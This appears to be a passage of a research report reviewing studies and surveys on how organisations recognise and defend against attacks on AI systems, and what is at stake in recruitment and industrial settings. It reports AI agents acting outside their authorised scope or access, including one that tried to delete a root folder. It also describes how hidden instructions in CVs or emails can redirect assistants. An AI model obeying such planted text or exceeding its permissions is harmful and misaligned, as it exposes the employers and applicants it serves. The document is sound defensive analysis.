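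| Technical factors such as accuracy matter too | Consistent with the answers | About two-thirds expected safeguards to affect accuracy most |

The last two hypotheses were easy to support, because participants only had to rate factors that the researchers had listed. The first hypothesis is the most interesting, since it suggests that companies should teach security to their machine-learning engineers, but the evidence for it comes from mistakes in the statistics.

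Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It gives the probability of a result at least as unlikely as the one observed if background made no difference. The paper's formulas give only the probability of the exact result observed, which is smaller. For example, seven of the 12 participants had studied security. Of the 792 ways to choose seven people from 12, 28 produce the observed pattern of answers, a probability of 0.035. Another 29 produce even less likely patterns, so the correct figure is 57/792, or 0.072, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

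The other two reported links are much weaker still. The correct figure is about 0.80 for work experience in security, where the paper has 0.017, and about 0.73 for education in privacy, where it has 0.001. Both of the paper's figures also contain arithmetic errors, because its own formulas give about 0.012 and 0.177. There was also little variation to explain, because 11 of the 12 participants already considered security extremely or moderately relevant to machine learning. This survey doesn't show that people with a security background are more alert to the attacks, although such a background may well have that effect.

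Two participants felt that companies could avoid attacks by following basic security hygiene. Eight participants had worked with neural networks, and five of them chose poisoning as the best description of how someone might attack one. Poisoning was also the most common choice in 2020. The paper also summarises two larger studies that reached similar conclusions. One, from 2021, covered 72 practitioners and found that awareness was low because they put a working product ahead of security. The other, from 2023, drew on 21 interviews and suggested a lack of exposure to the attacks and to the tools for studying them.

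### Developers of agents worry more about leaks than attackers

Agents give attackers more to exploit, and agent developers are among the few people who can limit what an injection does. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All had worked on the risks of an agent that people outside their team would use.

The interviews took about an hour. Before the interview, each developer had chosen the three principles that mattered most for the product, such as reliability or accountability, and rated the risks the researchers had listed under each. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. The developer then drew a diagram of one risk, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls the team had put in place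 for each.

The most common concern was inaccurate output, which 19 developers raised. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of confidential information. Ten raised what Lee and colleagues call attacks on the agent's resources, meaning the tools and data it connects to. But this category mixes attacks with accidents. Lee and colleagues' example is an agent that the company's security team flagged for trying to delete a root folder, with no attacker involved.

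The paper prints all 35 ranked lists. Three of the risks involve an attacker: attacks on outside resources, unauthorised use of the agent, and injections that cross a trust boundary. At least one of these appears in 16 lists. Leaks of confidential information also appear in 16 lists, though not the same 16. Assuming the paper prints each list in order of rank, an attacker risk comes first in three lists and leaks come first in 13. If the developers had ranked the risks at random, each kind would have come first about five times.

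The developers were therefore more concerned about the harm than about who might cause it. This may be reasonable, because an agent that can't read a file can't leak it, whether the cause is a fault or an injected instruction. But the difference matters in testing, because a team that pictures an accidental leak will check whether ordinary requests expose private data, while a team that pictures an attacker will also put hostile text in the documents the agent reads.

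The absence of attacks from the other 19 lists means less, because developers could only rank risks filed under the principles they had chosen. All 16 developers who listed an attack had chosen "Reliability and Safety", but only 3 of the other 19 had.

Developers prioritised a risk when it threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered whether it would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether users would abandon the product, 12 how badly it could fail after release, and 11 whether it could break regulations. They considered security mostly as part of these concerns. One developer feared that a malicious prompt could let someone tamper with the agent's tools, and another, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect every step from prompt injection.

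A risk could also rank higher because it was hard to prevent. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because there were many unpredictable ways to make an agent leak and nobody fully understood how to stop them. David C gave similar reasons for treating prompt injection as a residual risk.

The safeguards they described resemble the restrictive designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. Fifteen developers restricted the agent with fixed steps or answer formats, and seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions. Nine controlled which data or tools it could reach. One team's agent could not use a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the company hadn't approved the search engine to receive such data. Adopters can break up Willison's lethal trifecta this way, by separating private data from a means of sending it out.

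Many developers also understood that written instructions are weak protection. Teams often tell an agent in its prompt what it may and may not do, and eight developers worried that the agent would break those rules. One said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards ran on language models.

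These developers probably knew more than most, because IBM has an internal AI ethics board and Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already dealt with risks. Even so, nine said they had to rely on their own judgement because agents were too new for established guidance, and ten struggled to find ways to assess the risks.

### Security staff who raise the attacks themselves

Interviewers can influence the answers by naming an attack, so it is useful to know which attacks people mention unprompted. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. They included analysts, engineers, managers and three "red teamers", who attack their own side's systems to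 find weaknesses.

Participants listed possible uses for language models, sketched an ideal workflow and criticised it. The interviewers then asked them to rate five risks: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, overreliance on the model, and data leaks. They had deliberately left out attack techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept raising them, so Thurner and colleagues added a category for attacks. They report that "many" participants raised attacks but give no exact count.

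This is better evidence of recognition than a tick on a list, although the study's setup gave participants a little help. The recruitment message said the study was about language models, and the interviewers asked for any other risks after discussing the five.

Some participants knew the attacks in detail. One analyst said that an injection could take over a model completely and that no reliable defence existed. A red teamer had found a misconfigured Copilot that revealed every employee's salary. The cause was faulty permissions, not an injection, but an injected instruction could have used the same access. Another red teamer wanted written procedures for responding to attacks on language models.

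Others were less certain. One engineer who used LLMs every day said, "I don't fully understand LLMs." Another thought the risk of attack was high for public systems and lower for private ones. That is true of direct injection, but EchoLeak showed that an outsider could reach an internal assistant by email.

Security operations centres are especially exposed to indirect injection because their work involves reading hostile material. One analyst's team had built a tool that used a language model to examine more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filter. A criminal who expected such a check could add text to an email instructing the model to call it harmless. The same attack is possible wherever a model summarises log entries that contain text from outside, such as a user name that a visitor typed.

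The participants rated excessive reliance on the model as the greatest of the five risks, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer might miss a real intrusion. An injection can also make the model miss an intrusion, and to the analyst this looks the same as an ordinary mistake. An analyst who still checks the evidence has a chance of noticing either.

### What a bank knows about its own AI tools

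Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, studied tools that collect and analyse information about attackers. In February and March 2025 they interviewed four people at banks and two consultants. They then received 14 survey replies, eight from people in finance and six from people in other sectors.

In the survey, five of the 14 respondents (35.7%) said they had directly encountered threats such as model evasion or data poisoning, and eight (57.1%) were aware of such threats but had not encountered them. The paper's abstract gives 28.6% for direct encounters, which is four people. The survey is too small for either figure to be used as an industry rate. Respondents who said yes may also have counted other kinds of incidents, as respondents did in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

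The interviews are more useful. The leader of a bank's cyber defence team said he would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against data poisoning and model manipulation. Another participant said that when a new tool arrives, nobody explains when its supplier last retrained it or how its performance is measured. On this report's scale, these banks had reached recognition but lacked the information to reach location. A security officer who knows what poisoning is still can't judge a tool's exposure without knowing what data it learns from and how often it does so.

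Buying habits made this harder. One consultant said that clients often adopted AI features because a product they already had included them, without a clear plan for using them. Karaosman and colleagues conclude that the models themselves lacked security, with little monitoring, little testing against attacks and few records for auditors.

### Recurring misunderstandings

Warnings about AI security often attribute particular mistakes to practitioners. The interview studies support some of these claims much better than others.

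There is good evidence that in 2020 analysts believed the provider had already handled security, trusting large publishers to have tested their libraries. More recent evidence is about responsibility within a single organisation. Fifteen of the 35 developers in the IBM study described feeling little responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that seemed outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and treated the remaining unpredictability as the organisation's responsibility.

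The belief that "the provider handles it" is partly true, which may be why it lasts. In the security operations study, an engineer felt unable to act on bias because the provider controls the training data, which an adopter usually can't change. But the belief may be wrong about permissions, because the adopter decides, for example, which mailbox the system may open.

The clearest evidence of the belief that attacks are a research curiosity also comes from 2020, when an analyst called them futuristic. Ranking them below phishing was reasonable then, because phishing was common and documented attacks on machine learning were rare. That ranking is harder to defend for language models, now that researchers have found hidden text in about 1% of real résumés. Most security staff interviewed in 2025 and 2026 treated such attacks as a present danger, although some knew of them only from demonstrations.

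These interviews give little sign that practitioners believe a filter solves prompt injection. Eleven IBM developers filtered their agents' inputs or outputs, but developers who used such controls often described them as unreliable. One complained that using a language model to do the checking meant "introducing another point of failure". Some participants in the security operations study did propose using a second model to check the first. That can catch ordinary errors, but if the second model reads the same hostile text, the text may mislead it too.

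David C's warning is about vendors who claim their products "stop" prompt injection. People who buy security products without building AI systems may well believe those claims, but these studies didn't interview them, and there is no good evidence on whether the belief is common.

The evidence that security professionals mistakenly equate prompt injection with database injection comes mainly from David C, who regards the mistake as common but doesn't claim to have counted how often it occurs. The interviews show a broader version of it, in which people treat attacks on AI as ordinary security problems with ordinary solutions. Participants at the start-ups drifted from discussing altered inputs to discussing cryptographic keys, and two of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues thought basic hygiene could prevent the attacks. Basic hygiene limits the damage, but a team that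 expects it to remove the weakness may give an agent more access after completing the usual checks.

Fewer warnings mention the mistake of treating a model as safe because it runs on the organisation's own servers. Almost all participants in the security operations study thought that hosting the model themselves would easily deal with data leaks. Self-hosting does keep the data away from the provider, but if the system reads outside text and can send messages, an injected instruction can still make it send the data to an attacker. One of the red teamers similarly said that a model on a company's own server was still a target.

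### What has changed since 2020

The studies suggest that specialists now know more about the attacks and are more likely to have done something about them. But no two studies used the same question with the same kind of people, so the table pairs their closest findings.

| Question | 2020 | Recent studies | Why the findings are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know the attacks? | 5 of 28 organisations had a working knowledge | 13 of 14 respondents to the finance survey had encountered or knew of such threats | Having heard of an attack is much easier than having a working knowledge of it |
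| Do they use safeguards? | 3 of 25 organisations secured their machine-learning systems | 11 of 35 agent developers filtered data and 9 controlled access | The IBM study took only developers who had already worked on risks |
| Do they trust the provider? | Many analysts assumed that common libraries were secure | 24 of 25 security staff distrusted model providers | The recent distrust mostly concerns how providers handle data |
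| Can they judge how exposed they are? | 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools and wanted guidance | 10 of 35 agent developers struggled to assess risks | The 2020 question covered every kind of tool, not only assessment |

How researchers chose participants affects the older and newer results differently. Kumar and colleagues picked organisations with fairly mature machine learning, most of them in sectors that take security seriously. Less prepared organisations probably knew no more than these did, so the study's low figures are informative despite the small sample.

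The same reasoning makes the recent results weaker evidence of progress. Thurner and colleagues excluded people with no experience of language models, found ten participants through their own industry contacts and relied on volunteers. Such people would be among the first to hear of prompt injection, so the results show that interested specialists know about it, but not how widely it is known beyond them.

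The small sample adds further uncertainty. Three organisations out of 25 is 12%, but even if the 25 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly have been from about 3% to 31%. A later study that found 25% would therefore not be clear evidence of improvement.

The systems and attacks being studied have also changed. The organisations interviewed in 2020 mostly built their own models with software libraries, and the list of attacks they chose from did not include prompt injection. The recent participants mostly discussed language models trained by others. Prompt injection is probably easier to understand than a calculated change to a thousand input features, because anyone can read an example in plain English. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the attacks being easier to understand, rather than from deeper knowledge of how machine learning fails.

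Improvement is clearest in how specialists talk about their own systems. In 2020, one engineer wanted to know the worst possible outcome if someone fooled a model, and didn't know what to expect. Some of the IBM developers could name a specific harm in their own product and the rule they had added against it, such as a ban on combining a confidential database with Google Search. That rule keeps confidential data out of an unapproved service and would limit some attacks, but it doesn't show that the team knew where an attacker could get in. The developers said they still lack reliable ways to test whether such rules work.

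Almost all of these participants build AI systems or work in security. An employer that buys a recruitment assistant may have no such staff, and the person who decides what the assistant can open may be an HR manager. The studies offer almost no evidence about what such a manager understands.

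## Why does awareness often fail to become protection?

A security officer can know that a CV may contain a hidden instruction and still work for an employer whose recruitment assistant would follow it. To protect the employer, somebody has to decide that the assistant may not send email on its own, change the setting, and notice if an update reverses the change. Many specialists understand the attacks, yet only 24% of UK businesses that use or are considering AI have security practices for it. The gap comes partly from how organisations assign decisions, buy tools and keep track of them.

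### Who owns the decision

HR might choose a recruitment assistant, IT might connect it to the mailbox, and the security team might hear about it afterwards. All three could know about prompt injection and still assume that someone else had decided whether the assistant may send email.

Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked security professionals how their organisations secure AI, and published the answers of over 300 people in September 2026 as the *AI Security Decisions Report*. The chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

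Respondents in the unsettled group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. The group has only about 40 people, so the ratio is imprecise. It also doesn't show that naming an owner produces controls, because an organisation that has barely started with AI may have neither. The survey was openly advertised to security leaders and probably attracted those interested in the subject, so organisations in general may be further behind.

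Responsibility falls to different people in other surveys. In a survey by the security company Acuvity, chief information officers led AI security in 29% of enterprises and CISOs in only 14.5%, Security Magazine reports. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in these professions who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), and 20% didn't know.

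One person can make security decisions while another answers for the harm, but only if the two talk to each other does this arrangement work. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, reports that most enterprises can name an owner for AI decisions but few know what happens once a risk becomes an incident. Only 19% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study said that their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026).

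### Controls that fit only part of the system

An owner still needs controls that suit the system. Zeltser and Yu's respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features from AI and cloud providers came next, then controls built in-house, and finally AI-security products.

Existing tools are a sensible place to start, as Zeltser says, because much of an AI system is ordinary software, data and accounts. But the three assets specific to agents (the connecting layer, the runtime data and the agent's identity) were the least likely to have dedicated controls. Respondents most often named two of these, runtime data and agent identities, as their greatest worry. Many of these professionals already know which parts are weak, so more warnings would probably change little.

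An existing system may protect a part of an AI system that has no dedicated control, but that protection can fall short. A mail filter that scans a CV for malware will let through a sentence hidden in the text. If that sentence turns the recruitment assistant into a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its own access, the access system will allow its searches and the log will record them as authorised.

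The security market may reinforce the gap between awareness and protection. Zeltser and Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems. Established vendors quickly extended their products to the AI versions of assets they already protected, while the markets for more unusual assets remain contested. A company that buys from its usual supplier may therefore get the least help with the parts of its AI systems that worry it most.

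IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) complicates this account, because many of the missing controls were ordinary ones. About one in five of the 602 organisations it covered reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those that did lacked proper access controls for AI. The causes often included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. Incident rates were similar for open-source models and for products from outside vendors.

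Across the whole study, 40% of organisations had access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, organisations with an AI incident were far less likely than the rest to have these controls (8%). That is consistent with the controls working, but these organisations may also have had weaker security generally. IBM, whose researchers did the study, sells identity and access products. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that the sample was not random and that the researchers measured associations, not causes.

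### AI that nobody has listed

Even well-chosen controls protect only the systems that an organisation knows about. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 58% intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, report that in the same study 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

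Most of these people mean no harm. Canale and Soulis trace the habit to departments that need tools faster than a central IT team can supply them. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) adds that shadow AI often enters through personal accounts and through AI features inside products the organisation already has. In the second case, the organisation approved the purchase years before the AI was added, so a review at that time couldn't have caught it.

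Agents are harder to find than chatbots. When an employee pastes text into a chatbot's web page, network controls can often record the visit. An agent may be a script of a few dozen lines on a laptop. It has no installer that would appear in a software inventory, and its encrypted connection looks like many others. It also acts with the privileges of whoever runs it. Many organisations lack real-time inventories of their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its survey found that only 5% used a single agent platform and 43% used four or more.

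Canale and Soulis tested how well software can find unapproved agents on a Windows computer. They ran 12 artificial agents and a set of ordinary programs, five times each. Two simple rules that looked only at behaviour, such as whether a program talks to a remote service and runs commands, also flagged ordinary programs that did the same. Their own detector also checks whether the remote service is an AI provider. It did not flag the ordinary programs, and it found every agent in most runs. But when an agent was active only intermittently, the detector caught it in about one scan in three.

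If scans ran hourly and were independent, the chance of missing such an agent through an eight-hour day would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. An agent that someone runs once for ten minutes could easily go undetected. The test used one computer, so it shows how detection can fail but gives little evidence of how often it fails in a real company.

Few organisations regularly check for unapproved AI. In IBM's study, 29% carried out regular audits for it, down from 34% a year earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery. Over the same period, the share of organisations in the sample that had a security incident involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43%. The study draws a new sample of breached organisations each year, so these figures may not reflect changes at any one company.

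### What staff do with chatbots

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) measured some of the habits that attacks depend on. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened an online sample of 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers invited them to a longer survey and excluded those who answered carelessly, leaving 906 people, 601 of whom used chatbots at work.

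| Behaviour at work | Share of the 601 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Entered text, documents or images that someone else had created | 39.3% | Outside content can carry a hidden instruction |
| Gave the chatbot access to another program, such as a calendar or email | 23.6% | An instruction can then cause actions |
| Did both | 12.0% | Together they give an outsider a possible route to the program |
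| Never removed sensitive details from what they entered | 18.8% | The provider receives the details |

The two risky habits went together somewhat more often than they would by chance. Of the 142 people who had connected a program, 72 (51%) also entered content from others, compared with 36% of those who had not.

Grosse and Ebert then tested what predicted each habit and found that neither concern about security and privacy nor confidence with technology predicted who entered outside content at work. The only significant predictor of connecting programs was whether the employer allowed chatbots. One question about concern did help predict who regularly removed sensitive details. Staff may have understood the warnings about pasting in private data without connecting their general concern to uploading a stranger's document. The evidence is limited, because the questions measured concern,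 not knowledge of prompt injection, and the predictors overlapped enough to hide some effects.

About a quarter of all regular users had also tried jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They did it for amusement, to test its limits or to get information, in about equal numbers. This is usually harmless, but employees will bring the same curiosity to an internal assistant that can open payroll files, so a company can't rely on the assistant's refusals to keep salaries private from its staff.

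These figures describe exposure. A document written by someone else may come from a trusted colleague, and the researchers didn't test whether any chatbot was vulnerable. People reported their own behaviour in a survey of about five minutes, and some may use AI inside other products without noticing. The survey took place before agents became common in offices, so the share who connect programs may well be higher now.

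### Stopping an AI system and explaining what it did

In ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour at most. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12% said it had one and tested it regularly.

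A "don't know" answer is ambiguous because the respondents included auditors and privacy staff, whose colleagues in IT operations may know which account to disable. But that knowledge is useful only if whoever first notices the problem can reach those colleagues in time. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from findings of a skills shortage.

ISACA's first announcement said that 43% of respondents had "high confidence" in their organisation's ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) describes the same group as "completely or fairly confident", so the share with high confidence is presumably below 43%.

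Shutting down an AI system quickly can't undo every harm. A recruitment assistant could reject a whole shortlist within a minute, before anyone halted it. Approval in advance would prevent that, but only 36% of ISACA's respondents said that people approve most AI actions before they happen. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 20% didn't know how their organisation supervises AI decisions. The low figure for prior approval isn't necessarily a problem, since people don't need to approve every draft or summary. It matters more whether they approve the actions that are hard to reverse, which ISACA's published results don't show.

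### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Enterprise Management Associates, a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. Of these, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, TechInformed reports. The 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on their organisation and 36% who said the problem was caught before it did material harm.

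These events were not necessarily attacks. EMA's report doesn't break down the effects by type, so it doesn't show how many cases involved an injected instruction and how many resulted from faults or badly set permissions. Someone also has to define "intended scope", and a company with precise rules will notice more violations than one with vague rules.

The survey gives better evidence about permissions. Nearly all respondents (94%) were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33% said that new agents received only the access their task required. So at least 61% must have been confident without following that practice. Some may have checked the access later, because 38% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, but an agent with too much access can still do damage between reviews.

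Many organisations would also struggle to reconstruct what happened. In the same survey, 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. About a third (32%) could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Seven organisations said they most often learned of such actions from a customer or partner.

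EMA carried out the research for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Even a random sample of 202 answers would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Another sponsored survey produced a much higher figure. Economist Enterprise (2026), working with the data-security company Rubrik, reported that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident related to an agent. The table shows that such figures reveal little about attacks on AI.

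| Figure | What it counts | What it shows about attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| EMA: 65% | Agents that acted outside their scope, including near misses | Very little, because faults and attacks are together |
| Economist Enterprise: 98% | Disruptive incidents related to agents | Very little, because the category is so broad |
| ISACA, Europe: 35% | Organisations that can't say whether an AI-powered attack has hit them | Nothing, because these attacks use AI and may have any target |
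| IBM: 21% | Breached organisations with a security incident involving an AI model or application | More than the others, but only for organisations that had already suffered a breach |

The distinction between faults and attacks matters most when a company spends money on defences, because a filter for hostile text won't stop an agent that has misunderstood its task.

### Speed, self-service and unproven claims

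Some organisations see the risk and go ahead anyway. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the announcement attributes to competition. In a survey by Apono, which sells access management, 98% of respondents said security and data concerns had slowed or narrowed agent projects, or added reviews, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. Both findings can be true, because a company can delay one project and still launch others faster than it can review them.

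People who benefit from a new tool often would not bear the loss if something went wrong. A recruiter who connects a chatbot to her mailbox may save an hour a day, while a leak would harm the applicants. Asking for approval takes time and may end in a refusal. Adding a free tool or switching on a feature also requires no purchase order, so procurement staff don't get a chance to ask about security.

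Staff can now build tools as well as adopt them. Canale and Soulis argue that agents make small tools nearly free to create, and that each may need its own accounts and connections. Zeltser and Yu's respondents reported AI-generated code more often than any other AI asset, but almost none named it as their main worry. The respondents' existing code checks may be good enough for software engineers, but they won't help if an HR manager asks a chatbot for a script and runs it on her own laptop.

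Strict approval processes for AI deployments don't seem to be spreading. In IBM's study, 38% of breached organisations had them, compared with 45% the year before. A ban is unlikely to be enough. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline approach. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with survey evidence that many employees already hide their use of AI.

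Staff also get little credit for shutting down unused AI agents properly. EMA found that organisations had paused or abandoned about 30% of their agent pilots. Mascellino reports that many of these agents kept their credentials and access to working systems. An attacker can still get in through a forgotten agent that reads an inbox, and nobody is watching its output.

The review of 100 agents found that outsiders can't verify most of the defences vendors claim, which makes it hard for buyers to recognise and reward careful suppliers. Certificates help only partly. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* explains that the NIST framework for AI risk and ISO 42001 cover committees and documentation but don't specify technical controls for agents, such as checking what a model puts into a tool call. A supplier that spends money on such checks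 can't easily prove their value to customers, so it has more reason to spend the money on features. Customers who believe the provider handles security have even less reason to ask about these checks.

### When waiting is reasonable

Acting slowly is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the employer's communications team uses a writing assistant that shortens press releases. It can't open company files, browse the web, remember earlier conversations or send anything, and an employee reads every result. A hostile sentence in a document could spoil a summary, but the employee would probably notice. A long security review or a dedicated security product could easily cost more than the harm it prevented.

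Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, told Help Net Security that AI agents with access to sensitive data or production systems need continuous adversarial testing, while lower-risk agents can rely on standard controls and occasional checks. IBM's findings give this some support because many of the AI incidents it studied began with familiar weaknesses that standard controls address.

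A company may also choose better specialised products if it waits a year, because the market is still unsettled. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations with technically specific AI security frameworks and those with broader governance. This admission carries some weight because Koyejo co-founded a company in this field. He expects specific controls to help, by analogy with multi-factor authentication, but buyers today have little evidence of how much.

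The argument for waiting depends on the tool staying as limited as it was when the company decided. An update may add web browsing, or an employee may connect a calendar, as 8% of workplace users in Grosse and Ebert's study had done. A company that waits should therefore write down the permissions its decision was based on and reconsider when any of them changes. It also needs a rule about confidential text from the start, because even a tool with no permissions sends whatever staff type to its provider.

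The recruitment assistant doesn't meet these conditions, because it reads strangers' files, holds private data and can send email. The employer could still put off buying an AI-security product if it uses settings it already controls to switch off automatic sending and narrow the assistant's access now.

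## What is at stake when the attacked system runs critical operations or decides about people?

The writing assistant and the recruitment assistant may run on the same language model and follow the same hidden instruction, but only the recruitment assistant can do serious harm. The harm depends on what the organisation lets each system do and on who finds out when something goes wrong.

### What makes an attack severe

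The severity of an attack depends on what actions the system can take, whether anyone can undo them, how many decisions the system makes before someone reviews them, and whether the people harmed can notice and appeal. An adopter can estimate all of these without knowing how the attack works.

An AI agent's permissions limit the damage an attacker can do through it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the agent made every change under its own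 identity. If the agent could only draft orders, the attacker could produce bad drafts but could not change contracts or approve payments.

Some attacks do permanent harm. A recruiter can correct a wrong score in a minute, but fixing a system does not undo a disclosure of private information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of language models in health systems, describes how one typed instruction could make a poorly secured hospital system list every patient with HIV.

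The number of affected decisions depends on the kind of attack. A hidden instruction in one CV may distort one score, while a false document in the folder of scoring criteria distorts every score until somebody finds it. An employer that receives 300 applications a month handles about 14 each working day. If a recruiter checks the scores weekly, up to 70 distorted decisions could go through before the check, and if she checks only at the end of the month, all 300 could.

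People notice some wrong decisions immediately. If a fraud model blocks a customer's card payment, she finds out at the till and can phone the bank. But a rejected job applicant gets the same letter whether the model assessed her fairly or an attacker misled it, so she has no particular reason to complain. An employer therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its system works properly.

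The table compares two versions of the recruitment assistant. Both read each CV separately, and both obey hidden instructions.

| | Can only return scores | Can also use the mailbox and applicant database |
|---|---|---|
| What a hidden instruction can do | Raise the score of the applicant who wrote it | Also reject other candidates, change their records or send their details out |
| Whether the employer can undo it | Yes, by reading the CV again | Rejections only in part, because candidates may have taken other jobs; leaks not at all |
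| Decisions before anyone looks | One | As many as the assistant makes before someone checks the outbox |
| Whether the person harmed can notice | Hardly, because a candidate who narrowly missed an interview doesn't learn why | Hardly for a rejection; for a leak, usually only if the employer discovers it and tells them |

The bottom row is almost the same for both versions. Narrow permissions limit the damage but don't make it visible to the people it harms.

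The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. This works well when the organisation bears the loss, as with a fraudulent payment, because its accountants will eventually find it. For decisions about people, an employer should also ask whether the person affected could discover an error, since otherwise it may never come to light. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, although they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

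### AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the turbines in a power station. A wrong output from an AI system used there can injure people or cut off a public service. The main international guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from seven countries, and the guidance is voluntary.

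CISA asks operators to understand ten kinds of risk, only one of which centres on attackers. In that one, someone manipulates the data, model or software, for example through prompt injection, to cause wrong results or bypass safety measures. Most of the others can arise without an attacker. For example, sensor data may be poor, a model may become less accurate as the plant changes, false alarms may distract operators, and a language model may invent an answer.

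A plant has to cope with a wrong output whatever its cause, so it makes sense to treat attacks and ordinary faults together, but an attack can then be mistaken for a fault. If a model's forecasts slowly get worse, the production process may have changed, or somebody may be feeding the model false readings. Retraining on recent data would correct for a changed process but make the poisoning worse, so an operator needs to check the sensors before retraining.

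AI also gives attackers something new to steal, because training a model usually means collecting operational data in one place. An intruder could use that data to plan a more precise attack on the plant. CISA singles out network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure or voltage readings stop being useful quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for longer.

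### Where AI may act in a plant

Engineers commonly divide industrial networks into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the company's office network at the top. CISA uses these levels to describe where operators use AI. The last column of the table adds the possible consequences of a successful attack on the AI at each level.

| Level | Typical use of AI | Possible result of an attack on the AI |
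|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors, valves and motors | These devices supply data for training models | False readings enter the training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small trained models detect anomalies or balance loads | The controller acts on a wrong classification immediately |
| 2: control-room systems | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators | Operators miss a fault or chase a false alarm |
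| 3: site-wide systems | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions | Staff service the wrong machine or postpone a necessary repair |
| 4 and 5: office networks | Language models and agents support business processes and analyse exported data | Managers receive misleading reports, or plant data leaks |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, though this isn't a rule. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices it.

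The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends selected data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over a forecasting model on the office network could then falsify its forecasts but couldn't use it to reach the pumps. Separating the model that reads CVs from the tool that sends email limits an attacker in the same way.

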